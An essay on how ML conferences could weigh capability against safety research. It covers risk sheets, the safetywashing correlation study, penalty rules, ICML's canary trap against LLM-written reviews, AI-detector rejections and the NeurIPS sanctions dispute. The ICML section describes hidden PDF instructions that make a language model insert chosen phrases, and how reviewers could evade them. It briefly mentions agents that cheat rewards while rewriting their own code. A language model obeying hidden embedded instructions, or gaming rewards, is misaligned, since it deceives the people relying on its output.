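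In the second part, authors explain why their work improves safety more than general capability, and describe a way it might hasten the dangers they want to prevent. They then tick a box if the work helps with any of a long list of general goals, including efficiency, reasoning, planning and recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly improving itself).

Hendrycks and Mazeika also want authors to test the balance by experiment. Authors would measure how much their method improves a safety score, such as how well a model detects unusual inputs, and whether it also improves ordinary performance, such as recognising images or playing video games. If both scores rise, the method may only have made the model more capable, and its effect on safety is unclear. If safety improves and general performance barely changes, the authors have a much better claim to have done safety research.

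Hendrycks and Mazeika completed a sheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand deliberately misleading inputs. They explain that the method lowers ordinary accuracy and makes training considerably more expensive. They count this as evidence that it improves the balance between safety and general capability, but they also tick the box for competitive pressure because companies may not want to accept those drawbacks. Under the question about hastening danger, they mention other research in which adversarial training improved language models overall.

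Some safety researchers say they must build more capable systems to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of important safety problems don't require this, and that other people will advance capability anyway. This is the argument from rivals again, but here it is a reason to hold back. Hendrycks and Mazeika are also sceptical of organisations that want to race ahead because they trust their own motives, since a lead over the whole field would be hard to keep.

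### The safetywashing study

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika joined a larger group to find out whether common safety tests measure anything other than capability. Their paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), is named for the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the tests on the same scale, then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so it works fairly well as a single capability score for each model. They then ranked the models by capability score and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.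 A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means the more capable models are always less safe on that test.

| Safety test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
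| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low, while the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests largely measure capability, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model.

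The results come from models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations may have changed since. A low correlation doesn't make a test good, because a useless test could also have one. A property can still be important if its correlation is high, although the correlation suggests it will improve without special effort as models become more capable.

### What a reviewer could do with these tools

Neither tool would help much with a paper that openly improves general capability. The risk sheet's list of general goals includes classification, prediction and optimization, so most NeurIPS authors would have to tick the box. The correlation study evaluates tests and does not measure how much a new method adds to the danger. A reviewer who applied the test of balance to Nemotron-Cascade would conclude that the method makes models more capable, which is already clear from the paper's title.

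The tools would be more useful for checking papers that claim to be about safety, especially if a conference exempted such papers from a rule on self-improvement. A reviewer could ask the authors to report general performance before and after applying their method, which is a normal request in peer review and would usually take little extra work. If they relied on a test such as TruthfulQA, the reviewer could point out that its scores correlate highly with capability and ask for another test.

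The risk sheet's question about how the work might hasten danger would also suit ordinary papers, because authors could not answer it with a list of benefits. But they would be assessing their own work, and they could have a language model write the answer.

Ren and colleagues have little faith in professional norms about how to use safety tests. Early research on whether image classifiers could cope with blurred or noisy pictures used a score that corrected for general accuracy, but later researchers gradually moved away from it. Ren and colleagues recommend designing tests whose scores don't rise with general capability, so that the tests don't depend on researchers following a norm. A conference can't do this when it judges a training method whose only purpose is to raise capability.

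### Speculation, lost benefits and arbitrary lines

Many researchers would object that all of this is speculation. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that people plan for other unlikely but severe disasters, and they cite estimates that put the existential risk from AI over the next century at a single-digit percentage. Part of the scenario is also less speculative than it was in 2022. In 2026 the organisers of an ICLR workshop wrote that recursive self-improvement "is no longer a speculative vision". But a system can improve itself and remain under control, and the researchers who build such systems mostly expect that it will. The objection is still a reason not to reject a paper over this risk, but it is a much weaker reason not to ask for a paragraph about it.

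Others worry about the benefits people would lose. A better reasoning method might soon help doctors and engineers, while its contribution to a disaster is uncertain. The loss and the gain in safety are both small if a conference rejects one paper, but both could be large if it rejects all such papers, and no one can say with confidence which would be larger. This uncertainty is a good reason to start with disclosure, which leaves the methods available to everyone.

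Any threshold would also be arbitrary. If reviewers looked more closely at efficiency gains above 10%, authors might ask why 9% was safe. Conferences already set arbitrary limits, such as the nine pages that NeurIPS allows for the main text. A worse problem is that authors could stay under the limit by dividing a gain of 15% between two papers. A threshold would also miss methods like the Transformer, whose advantage grows as developers use more computing power.

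Reviewers could instead ask authors to measure how much their method helps at several scales, and look more closely at methods that help more as models grow. That would focus attention on the few papers that seem to matter most. But many university groups couldn't afford the extra experiments, and a gain that grows with scale is also what reviewers most like to see.

### What the field rewards

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and noted every quality its authors presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned justice or autonomy.

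Birhane and colleagues studied 100 highly cited machine learning papers and found that only 15% explained how the work connected to a need in society. 98% did not mention any possible negative effect, one paper mentioned such effects without discussing them, and one discussed them. All 100 papers date from before NeurIPS introduced its impact statement, so authors now write about harm more often. The study covers only highly cited papers, but students learn to imitate these. A method that raises training efficiency offers two of the qualities that the study found most often, which may be why reviewers see it as an achievement before they consider whether it could be dangerous.

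The prizes at NeurIPS 2026 were more varied. NeurIPS announced four main-track Best Papers on 8 December. Nemotron-Cascade presented a training method for general-purpose reasoning models. The other three presented a way of comparing how neural networks organise information, a theorem that settles a question about learning that had been open since the 1990s, and a method that helps ecologists decide which wildlife recordings to check by hand. Both runners-up were theoretical. The program chairs do honour general-capability research, but they don't favour it over everything else. If they had decided to stop giving it prizes, they would have had to replace one of the six winners.

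Conferences also give research standing by hosting workshops, smaller meetings on a single subject. In April 2025, ICLR hosted *Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision*, a workshop organised by Setlur, Kang and colleagues on models that learn from data they or other models generated. A year later, ICLR hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in Rio de Janeiro, with Tencent and Meta as sponsors. Its organisers included Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving machines for decades, and staff of several large technology companies.

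On its site, ICLR says the workshop aims to build "powerful and reliable self-improving AI systems". The organisers list five research headings there, none of them safety. On the workshop's separate site they add a sixth, for alignment, security and safety, with stability over long periods and the risk that a system gets worse as examples. Those are real problems, but a system could be stable and keep improving while people lost the ability to stop it.

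The workshop accepted 110 papers. Of the 106 spotlights, posters and short papers in ICLR's *Accepted Papers*, three have titles that are clearly about keeping AI systems safe or aligned with what people want, including one on agents that cheat to earn a reward while improving their own code. A few others are about social bias or making models forget data. Titles are a rough guide, and some of the remaining papers may well discuss safety, but a student reading the list would conclude that self-improvement is a normal and promising subject to work on.

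NeurIPS chose 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals for 2026, including one on autonomous machine learning research and several on the safety or reliability of agents. It asked reviewers to consider scientific merit and broader impacts, but most of its criteria concerned quality, originality, speakers and organisation. At least two reviewers read each proposal, and they could see who the organisers were and what they wanted to achieve. The workshop chairs could require any workshop on self-improving systems to include sessions on keeping them under human control. Applying this rule would mean checking a few hundred proposals, most of which state their subject in the title.

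## What conferences punish and how hard

If NeurIPS or ICML catches someone breaking its rules, it can reject everything that person submitted that year and tell other conferences about it. In 2026 the two conferences rejected hundreds of papers for misconduct, though the offences had little to do with harm to society.

### Penalties in the 2026 rules

The NeurIPS handbook and ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* contain most of the penalties:

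| Conference | Offence | Possible penalties |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Plagiarism, or collusion with reviewers | Rejection of all the person's current papers, removal from reviewing, notice to employers and other conferences, sanctions at future conferences |
| NeurIPS | Breaking the Code of Ethics | Withdrawal of the paper's published status, removal from reviewing, notice to employers and other conferences, sanctions at future conferences |
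| NeurIPS | Grossly negligent reviewing | Desk rejection of the reviewer's own papers |
| ICML | Wrong length or format, or failure to hide the authors' names | Desk rejection of the paper |
| ICML | Collusion, neglect of reviewing, or hidden text meant to manipulate a language model | Desk rejection of all the person's papers |

ICML also keeps a list of people who have violated its ethics standards, and may show it to other conferences and journals that ask.

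NeurIPS's written rules punish a breach of its Code about as severely as collusion. The drafters seem to have copied the penalties from the section on collusion, because the ethics clause also includes a threat to inform "the colluding parties home institutions". In practice NeurIPS has been much more lenient and has let offenders revise and resubmit, so someone who writes about self-improving agents has little reason to fear that it will contact their employer.

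A new ICML rule might help enforce a limit on capability research. Authors must cite and discuss their own related submissions, and ICML may reject all of their papers if they don't. The rule is meant to stop "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. If a conference looked more closely at large efficiency gains, this rule would make it riskier to hide such a gain by splitting it across several papers.

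### ICML's hidden instructions

Researchers disagree about whether reviewers should use language models, so ICML offered two policies for 2026. Policy A prohibited any use except incidental use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Under Policy B, reviewers could use a model to understand a paper and polish their review, but they had to judge the paper themselves. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said either policy was fine.

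The organisers then set a trap, which *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes. For each submission, they picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They added text to the PDF that human readers couldn't see, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and pasted its answer into the review form, the phrases would usually appear there.

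The chance of picking any particular pair of phrases was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write both by accident. A person also checked every suspicious review, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text. The organisers later estimated a 0.0001 probability that they had wrongly flagged even one review.

ICML found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model had broken the rule in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. It deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had broken the rule in more than half of their reviews. Newser's *AI Conference Balks at Nearly 500 Papers for Improper AI Use* (2026) explains that ICML requires every paper to have an author serve as a reviewer. If that author had broken the rule, ICML desk-rejected the paper. Violations by 398 reviewers led it to reject 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions.

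The method must have missed many more violations than it falsely flagged. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, but a reviewer could delete the instruction or reword the model's answer, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. ICML took no action under Policy B, where the phrases could not have shown whether a reviewer had asked the model to polish a review or to write one.

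A fairer complaint is that the penalty also unfairly punished the reviewers' co-authors, who lost a paper, however good it was, because of what one author had done while reviewing someone else's. ICML also caught the reviewers by hiding instructions to language models in papers, which it forbids authors to do.

### AI-written position papers at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field instead of presenting new results. For 2026, the track's chairs required authors to write their papers substantially by themselves, use AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes, and declare how they had used it. NeurIPS (2026) argues that anyone who submits AI-generated text leaves reviewers to check it.

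The chairs used a commercial detector called Pangram. It divides a paper into passages and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. If the probability is above 75%, it flags the passage, and the paper's score is the share of passages flagged. At first the chairs used passages of 250 to 350 words, and Pangram flagged every passage in 273 of the 969 submissions. A few AI-written sentences might be enough to flag a passage that long, so the chairs switched to passages of about 100 words and set these thresholds:

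| Score | Other evidence | Papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or had another paper rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or made no declaration | 22 |

The chairs rejected these 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, and normally allowed no appeal. Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and the chairs gave their authors until 15 June to show that they had followed the rule. These authors had to submit versions of the paper from before and just after they used AI, with an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance.

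The chairs had first tested the detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, written before ChatGPT existed, and none scored 50% or more. It also flagged none of the permitted uses they tried, such as proofreading, although they had only ten text samples. Earlier audits had found a false alarm rate below 0.1%, which would mean about one wrongly flagged paper in this track.

*NeurIPS 2026 Used an AI Detector to Reject Papers Without Validating It* reports a complaint by a researcher, S. Berezin, that nobody had validated Pangram on academic machine learning writing. Given the tests, that is an overstatement. besthub.dev's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* makes the better point that nobody knows which of the actual submissions were AI-written, so nobody can say how often the detector was wrong about them.

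It also objects that the chairs used a high score to doubt an author's declaration, then used that doubt to justify rejecting the paper. Someone who honestly declared no AI use could have a paper rejected at a score of 50%, while someone who admitted using AI was safe below 80%. At least one rejected paper reportedly scored 69%, so its authors must have denied using AI or left out the declaration.

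Even a perfect detector could not have settled every case, because the chairs' rule depended on how authors had used AI. The chairs concede that authors who use it responsibly are often "indistinguishable" from those who break the rule. They decided that authors should have to prove their use was responsible.

### Why ethics rules lead to so few rejections

NeurIPS rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds in 2021, or about 0.01% of submissions. ICML rejected more than 180 times that share of its submissions for forbidden use of language models. ICLR desk-rejected 4% of its 2026 submissions for breaking rules on procedure or content. These figures come from different conferences and years, but that can't explain such a wide gap.

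ICML had defined the offence beforehand, and every reviewer it punished had agreed to the rule. The evidence was a pair of phrases that anyone could look for in the review. Hardly anyone would defend breaking such a promise, and some of the reviewers wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility. The NeurIPS position track's rule was clear enough, but the practice it banned was common and the evidence was a score from a company's software. Its chairs still rejected a far larger share of papers, and met more reasonable objections.

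A rule on loss of control would start without any of ICML's advantages. Neither conference has defined the offence, reviewers have no agreed evidence to look for, and many respected researchers would defend the work.

ICML enforced a rule without first settling the argument behind it. Its members still disagree about language models in reviewing, but they can agree that people should keep their word. A conference could treat self-improving agents similarly by asking authors whether a person approved each change an agent made to its own code. If the authors said yes and their logs showed otherwise, the conference could punish them for making a false statement, which ICML already forbids. Even area chairs who think loss of control is a fantasy could support that penalty. But authors who truthfully answered no would go unpunished.

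### What an author risks

Economists who study crime often estimate deterrence by multiplying three numbers:

Expected cost = chance of detection × chance of a sanction once detected × cost of the sanction

Suppose NeurIPS would accept a paper on a self-improving agent unless it had ethical objections, and a rejection would delay the paper by 120 days, the wait for another conference's decision. By a mid-range estimate from 2021, reviewers flag about 20% of the papers they should, and NeurIPS rejected one of that year's 265 flagged papers on ethical grounds. The expected delay is therefore 0.20 × 1/265 × 120 days, or about two hours.

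Even two hours is a high estimate, because no current rule forbids the paper. The other rows below assume that NeurIPS has adopted a clear ban and that the chairs enforce it in 90% of the cases they detect. The detection rate for automated screening is a guess.

| Situation | Detection | Sanction if detected | Cost in days | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics rules as applied in 2021 | 20% | 0.4% | 120 | 2 hours |
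| Clear ban, same reviewers | 20% | 90% | 120 | 22 days |
| Clear ban, with the author excluded for a year | 20% | 90% | 365 | 66 days |
| Clear ban, automated screening | 80% | 90% | 120 | 86 days |
| Clear ban, automated screening, author who barely needs the paper | 80% | 90% | 5 | 4 days |

A clear rule that chairs were willing to enforce would do the most to deter researchers, since the chance of a sanction is now close to zero and no penalty can make up for that. After that, better detection would help more than a longer exclusion. Even the best system would have little effect on an engineer whose employer doesn't care about publications. A student would change projects only if the expected penalty outweighed the project's advantages over the next best one, such as a better chance of a job.

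The calculation also assumes that people know the odds. A reviewer who pasted a model's answer into the ICML form had roughly an 80% chance of being caught and, if caught, was almost certain to lose any paper that depended on their reviewing. Yet 506 people did it, presumably because they did not know about the trap or did not expect anyone to check. A conference that wanted to deter capability research would have to publicise its enforcement.

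Reviewers' mistakes weaken deterrence too. If reviewers flagged harmless agent papers nearly as often as dangerous ones, authors would gain little by choosing a harmless project. Heavier penalties would do more harm to wrongly flagged authors, and might make chairs reluctant to punish anyone.

The table leaves out loss of reputation. ICML did not name the 398 reviewers in its announcement, but each presumably had to explain to co-authors why their paper had been thrown out. Those conversations must have been unpleasant, and they probably did more to strengthen the norm than the lost months did. An author whose paper NeurIPS refused over loss of control might instead get sympathy from co-authors, because they would have known what the paper was about.

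### The dispute over US sanctions

In March 2026 NeurIPS announced, apparently by mistake, a rule that would have excluded a large group of researchers. In a new handbook published on 23 March, it said that American law prohibited it from providing services such as peer review to people representing sanctioned institutions. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) quotes the handbook's original wording that NeurIPS was therefore "unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions". The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers several lists.

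The strictest of these is the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). The government freezes their assets and forbids Americans to do business with them. Another list names companies that the government associates with the Chinese military, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The government only bans Americans from trading these companies' securities. By linking to the general tool, NeurIPS appeared to bar companies on both lists. According to Baptista, who covered the dispute for Reuters, NeurIPS had previously barred only SDNs.

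The China Computer Federation, a professional society, responded on 25 March. *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明* (Zhan, 2026) reports that the federation urged Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. The federation also threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, stopped taking applications for money to attend NeurIPS. It also said that applicants for its own projects could not count NeurIPS 2026 papers among their main achievements.

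Individual researchers also refused to work for the conference. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that two Tencent researchers, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, declined senior roles. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no link to any listed institution, refused to review because the policy "unfairly harms researchers".

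NeurIPS narrowed the rule on 27 March, four days after publishing the handbook. It apologised and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers (NeurIPS, 2026). The corrected rule, *Institutional Eligibility*, still bars submissions from SDNs and anyone NeurIPS reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. That group is smaller, but it still includes about 873 Chinese entities on the SDN list, according to Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.

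The boycott probably made NeurIPS correct the rule sooner, but it is weaker evidence of the boycotters' power than it looks, because NeurIPS lost little by dropping only restrictions that the law had never required. It kept the restrictions it believes the law requires, although no court has decided whether peer review counts as a service under these sanctions.

The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that CAST kept its measures in place after the apology. It also reports that a Chinese scientist who had been an area chair said many colleagues would not submit for fear of harming their careers. NeurIPS still received far more main-track papers than the year before, but without a breakdown by country, nobody can tell how many Chinese researchers stayed away.

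### Excluding people and excluding research

NeurIPS depends on the people it might exclude. The Wire China cites an analysis that put China ahead of the United States in papers presented at the 2025 conference, while *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland institutions' share of accepted papers at 12% to 15%. The two figures must rest on different counting methods, but on either one Chinese researchers write, and presumably review, many of the papers. If many reviewers refuse to serve, the chairs cannot replace them in a few weeks.

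A ban on a kind of research would in some ways be easier to defend than a ban based on employer. A Huawei engineer would have to change jobs to comply with a rule against Huawei, but someone who works on self-improving agents can submit a different paper. Outsiders such as Tan objected to the sanctions rule because it punished people for where they worked. NeurIPS banned weapons research without facing a comparable boycott, partly because few of its members wanted to publish such work.

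A topic ban would be harder to apply, however, because reviewers would have to decide what each paper was about, while NeurIPS can check an employer's name against a list. The organisers also could not tell angry members that the law required the ban.

The number of people affected would matter most. A narrow rule on agents that rewrite their own training code would inconvenience a few groups, and most reviewers would probably keep working. A ban on general-capability research would affect many of the people who run the conference, and they could organise a boycott at least as effective as the Chinese one.

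After March 2026, Chinese researchers would also have reason to suspect the motives behind any new exclusion. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released methods that changed how other companies build models, so a rule against publishing such methods could look like an American attempt to slow them down. Involving Chinese researchers in writing the rule would help, but in 2025 the public list of NeurIPS board members included nobody from a mainland Chinese institution.

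## How NeurIPS, ICML, ACL and CVPR differ, and what acting together would take

If NeurIPS refuses a paper, its authors can send it to ICML or ICLR within months. A paper about language can also go to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and a paper about images to the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). A refusal matters more if these other conferences have similar rules.

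### Seven sets of rules

ACL's conferences, which include NAACL in North America and EMNLP, share the reviewing system ACL Rolling Review. Authors fill in a checklist that asks, among other things, whether they discussed the potential risks of their work. They may answer no if they give a reason, but ACL Rolling Review desk-rejects papers whose authors systematically leave reasons out. *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, a notice from ACL Rolling Review (2025), announced that EMNLP and later ACL conferences would print the answers with accepted papers. The organisers hoped authors would think more carefully if colleagues could read their answers.

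CVPR has softened its ethics guidance. In 2022 it "strongly" encouraged authors to discuss their work's consequences for society, whereas in 2026 it invited them to think about possible harms. It still expects a discussion if the harm could be significant, or if reviewers might see it that way. An ethics committee advises the program chairs on flagged papers, and the chairs expect to reject one only in exceptional circumstances. CVPR also began collecting reports on the computing power behind each paper, with awards for efficiency, but reviewers don't see the reports and so can't use them to identify the largest projects.

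ICLR 2027 requires authors to state how they used AI but only recommends an ethics statement. ICLR tells people not to read the principles in its code of ethics as "prescriptive", but it can reject work that violates the code. The journal TMLR expects papers to discuss harm where relevant, and evaluates them partly on the depth of that discussion.

USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, has the strictest rules. It requires an ethics appendix of up to one page. Authors must consider everyone the research might affect, including society at large, now and in the future. They must describe the harms they have not prevented, and explain separately why they went ahead with the research and why they want to publish it. The chairs may desk-reject a paper if the appendix is missing, inadequate or wrongly titled.

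| Venue | What authors write about harm | Published? | Who flags papers | Can ethics alone sink a paper? | General capability or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Checklist answers with reasons | Yes | Reviewers, area chairs | Yes, in extreme cases | Generic methods excused from discussing remote effects |
| ICML | Impact statement, which can be a stock sentence | Yes | Reviewers | Yes for misconduct, unclear for harm | No full treatment of speculative risks needed |
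| ACL Rolling Review | Checklist answers, optional ethics section | Yes | Reviewers, action editors | Yes | Foundational work should discuss risks if authors see a path to an application |
| CVPR | Discussion if harm could be significant | As part of the paper | Reviewers | Yes, in exceptional cases | General methods described as hard to assess |
| ICLR | Recommended statement | As part of the paper | Reviewers | Yes | General duty to avoid harm |
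| TMLR | Discussion where applicable | As part of the paper | Reviewers | Yes, rarely | Warning against excessive speculation |
| USENIX | Mandatory appendix | Yes | Reviewers, who evaluate every paper's ethics | Yes | Future effects on society, but most capability work is out of scope |

None of the seven asks about loss of control by name. ACL's rules would be especially hard to use for starting a new norm, because they rely on norms that researchers already share. Its *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* tell ethics reviewers to look for an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of language research. If reviewers can't connect a concern to ACL's code, they should consider whether the community agrees that it is a problem. Making language models more capable is well within ACL's norms, so a reviewer who followed this advice would have to let it through.

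More of USENIX's rules would apply to an agent that rewrites its own training code. Authors who submit to USENIX must attest that their plans after publication are ethical, whereas NeurIPS reviewers can't consider the plans of anonymous authors. USENIX also doesn't let authors defend their work by pointing out that others have published something similar, and it says that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it.

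USENIX Security has the strictest ethics rules, but it would reject most such papers before anyone read the appendix, because it does not consider research that mainly makes machine learning work better or more efficiently.

### Shared wording, different histories

The organisers of these venues have borrowed heavily from one another. ICML adapted the NeurIPS Code, and ACL took much of its checklist from the one NeurIPS introduced in 2021. CVPR adapted NeurIPS's 2021 guidelines, and ECCV, a European vision conference, adapted CVPR's. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026), the code of a European machine learning conference, draws on ICLR's. The paper template for ACM CCS, another security conference, refers authors to the USENIX policy.

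If NeurIPS put a good sentence about self-improving systems in its checklist, many other venues could therefore copy it within a few years, without a joint meeting. Less helpful sentences spread the same way. For example, TMLR and CVPR both repeat NeurIPS's remark that it is hard to hold any one paper responsible.

Differences between the conferences' rules often reflect the work researchers do in each field. Language researchers collect people's posts and pay crowdworkers to label them, so much of ACL's checklist is about consent, pay and data licences. Vision researchers work with faces, and CVPR suggests that authors replace a harmful application with a harmless one when their method doesn't depend on the harmful one, for example by classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity.

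Security researchers can hurt people during an experiment. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system without asking its developers. A leading security conference accepted their paper, known as "Hypocrite Commits", in 2021, and the developers objected. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers about ethics rules at the field's top four conferences. Nine mentioned the "Hypocrite Commits" paper when explaining why the rules had become stricter, though one thought it had only sped up a change already under way.

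Even so, the change was slow. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in 2013, in a single sentence of its call for papers, then set up an ethics committee in 2022 and made ethics sections mandatory in 2025. Throughout those twelve years, security researchers could point to victims and angry developers. People who want a rule about loss of control are asking for it before any disaster has happened. That is sensible given what they fear, but it leaves them with much less to show a sceptical colleague.

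### What happened to flagged papers

NAACL 2021 was the first ACL conference with an ethics committee, and ACL's main conference followed a few months later. The figures below come from the two committees, NAACL's and the one that wrote ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021):

| | NAACL 2021 | ACL 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers referred | 156, including 143 of 1,797 in the main track | About 247 |
| Dropped after a first check | 43 | 50 |
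| Conditional acceptance recommended | 15 | 28 |
| Rejection recommended | 4 | 0 |

ACL's zero is misleading because the committee ruled only on papers that were otherwise going to be accepted. It says several papers it would have refused had already failed the technical review, and some of those had flaws in their methods that were also ethical problems. The committee welcomed this because it wanted ordinary reviewers to treat an ethical fault like an error in a proof.

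NAACL's program chairs seem to have been more lenient than their ethics committee. According to their *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, they accepted seven papers conditionally and eventually rejected one. Some of the committee's other recommendations may have concerned the two smaller tracks, but reviewers had referred only 13 papers from those. The chairs concluded that a program committee is the wrong body for ethics review, because it sees a study only after the work is done. They wanted to leave most ethics review to universities' ethics boards and lawyers. That would do little about loss of control, since those boards mainly protect people who take part in experiments, and a paper on a self-improving agent may have no participants.

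Ethics review may have improved the ethics sections that authors wrote. Benotti and Blackburn (2022), in *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*, found such sections in 90 of the 572 long papers at ACL 2021. In papers that had gone through ethics review, 69% of the sections discussed possible harms, compared with 43% in other papers. The sections in ethics-reviewed papers were also longer, at 46 lines against 26. Part of the gap must exist because reviewers flagged papers that had more harms to discuss, but the committee also made acceptance conditional on changes.

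Flagging has the same weaknesses at ACL as at NeurIPS. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complain that a "huge majority" of flags come without a reason. Only about 4% of ACL submissions get a full ethics review. In 2023, ICLR's five program chairs went through 190 flagged papers themselves to decide which to send to their ethics committee.

In the first round of its 2025 conference, USENIX rejected more than 20% of submissions, mostly because authors had left out the new ethics section. That rate is far higher than any NeurIPS has reached on ethical grounds, but it mostly reflects how many authors missed an instruction. One program chair told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Some junior researchers admitted copying their ethics sections from other papers or having a language model write them. Still, more than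 half of the interviewees said that writing such a section helped them reflect on their work.

### What one refusal costs an author

Suppose an author is willing to submit a paper to four venues, one after another, and each has a 25% chance of accepting it. That rate is realistic, since CVPR accepted about 26% of submissions in 2026. It received 16,000 submissions (Robotics & Automation News, *CVPR 2026 fields 16000 paper submissions on technical advances in AI*, 2026) and chose 141 papers for talks, which was 3.4% of those it accepted (CVPR, 2026), so it accepted about 4,100.

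If the four decisions are independent, the chance that all four venues reject the paper is 0.75 multiplied by itself four times, or about 32%:

Chance of acceptance somewhere = 1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 68%

If one venue refuses all papers of this kind, the author has three chances left:

1 − 0.75^3 ≈ 58%

One conference acting alone costs the author about ten percentage points. The cost rises as more join:

| Venues that refuse | Chance of acceptance somewhere | Points lost through the latest refusal |
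|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | |
| 1 | 57.8% | 10.5 |
| 2 | 43.8% | 14.1 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 18.8 |
| 4 | 0% | 25.0 |

Each venue that joins a boycott of a research topic matters more than the one before. This makes a boycott harder to organise, because the last venue outside it would receive the papers the others reject, including some very good ones. An author can also replace a venue that refuses the work with a fifth. If the chance of acceptance there is also 25%, the overall chance returns to 68% and the author loses only time.

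Real attempts are not independent, mainly because the same paper goes to every venue. Suppose half of all papers are strong, with a 45% chance of acceptance at each attempt, and half are weak, with a 5% chance. The average is still 25%, but only 55% of papers get in within four attempts, and 49% within three. One venue's refusal lowers the share accepted by about six points instead of ten, because strong papers usually get in elsewhere and weak ones seldom do.

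Authors improve their papers after reading reviews, which raises the odds of acceptance at the next conference. But rivals may publish the same idea first, or the next conference may pick a reviewer who has already rejected the paper. Conferences forbid authors to submit a paper to two of them at once, so four attempts can take more than a year. In machine learning, that delay may hurt authors more than the reduced chance of acceptance.

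A paper that one conference rejects on ethical grounds can still be accepted by another. One researcher whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed had seen this happen with two top conferences, the first of them in security. Two others weren't worried about refused papers appearing in lesser venues, because hardly anyone counts those publications. They may be right about security, but the calculation above concerns four venues whose publications all count.

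### What a joint policy would need

Common wording would be the easiest part. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR could link to one page on self-improving systems, as ACM CCS links to the USENIX policy. They would also have to remove conflicting passages from their own policies. If ICML kept its exemption for speculative risks, authors who didn't want to discuss loss of control could submit there instead. CVPR would need to apply the same rule to its new Findings track, which is for sound papers with smaller advances. Otherwise, the track could take papers that the main conference had refused under that rule.

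Conferences already share some records. USENIX lets its chairs show submissions to the chairs of other conferences to catch authors who have sent the same paper to both, and CVPR reports such authors to the other venue. Sharing rejections on ethical grounds would be technically similar but much less fair, because authors may have fixed the problem since the first conference saw the paper. A reviewer who knew about the earlier rejection would find it hard to judge the new version afresh. After the OpenReview leak at ICLR, authors would also have good reason to ask who could see the shared records.

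Hantke and colleagues suggest that ethics committees publish anonymised accounts of their rejections, so that people could learn where the limits are without creating a lasting record against any author. ACL already asks its ethics chairs to record how many papers reviewers flagged, how many the committee examined, and how many the conference rejected on ethical grounds. If all venues kept the same counts, outsiders could at least see whether a rule on self-improvement was being applied.

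Agreement across countries would be harder. ACL tells ethics reviewers to apply its own code rather than national laws, so a reviewer may not insist that authors pay the British minimum wage. ICML has copied its list of banned practices from EU law. ACL's approach seems better for a rule about superintelligence, especially after the dispute over US sanctions at NeurIPS. NAACL had 38 ethics reviewers from 22 countries, and none reviewed a paper from their own country because the chairs wanted to protect them from reprisals at home.

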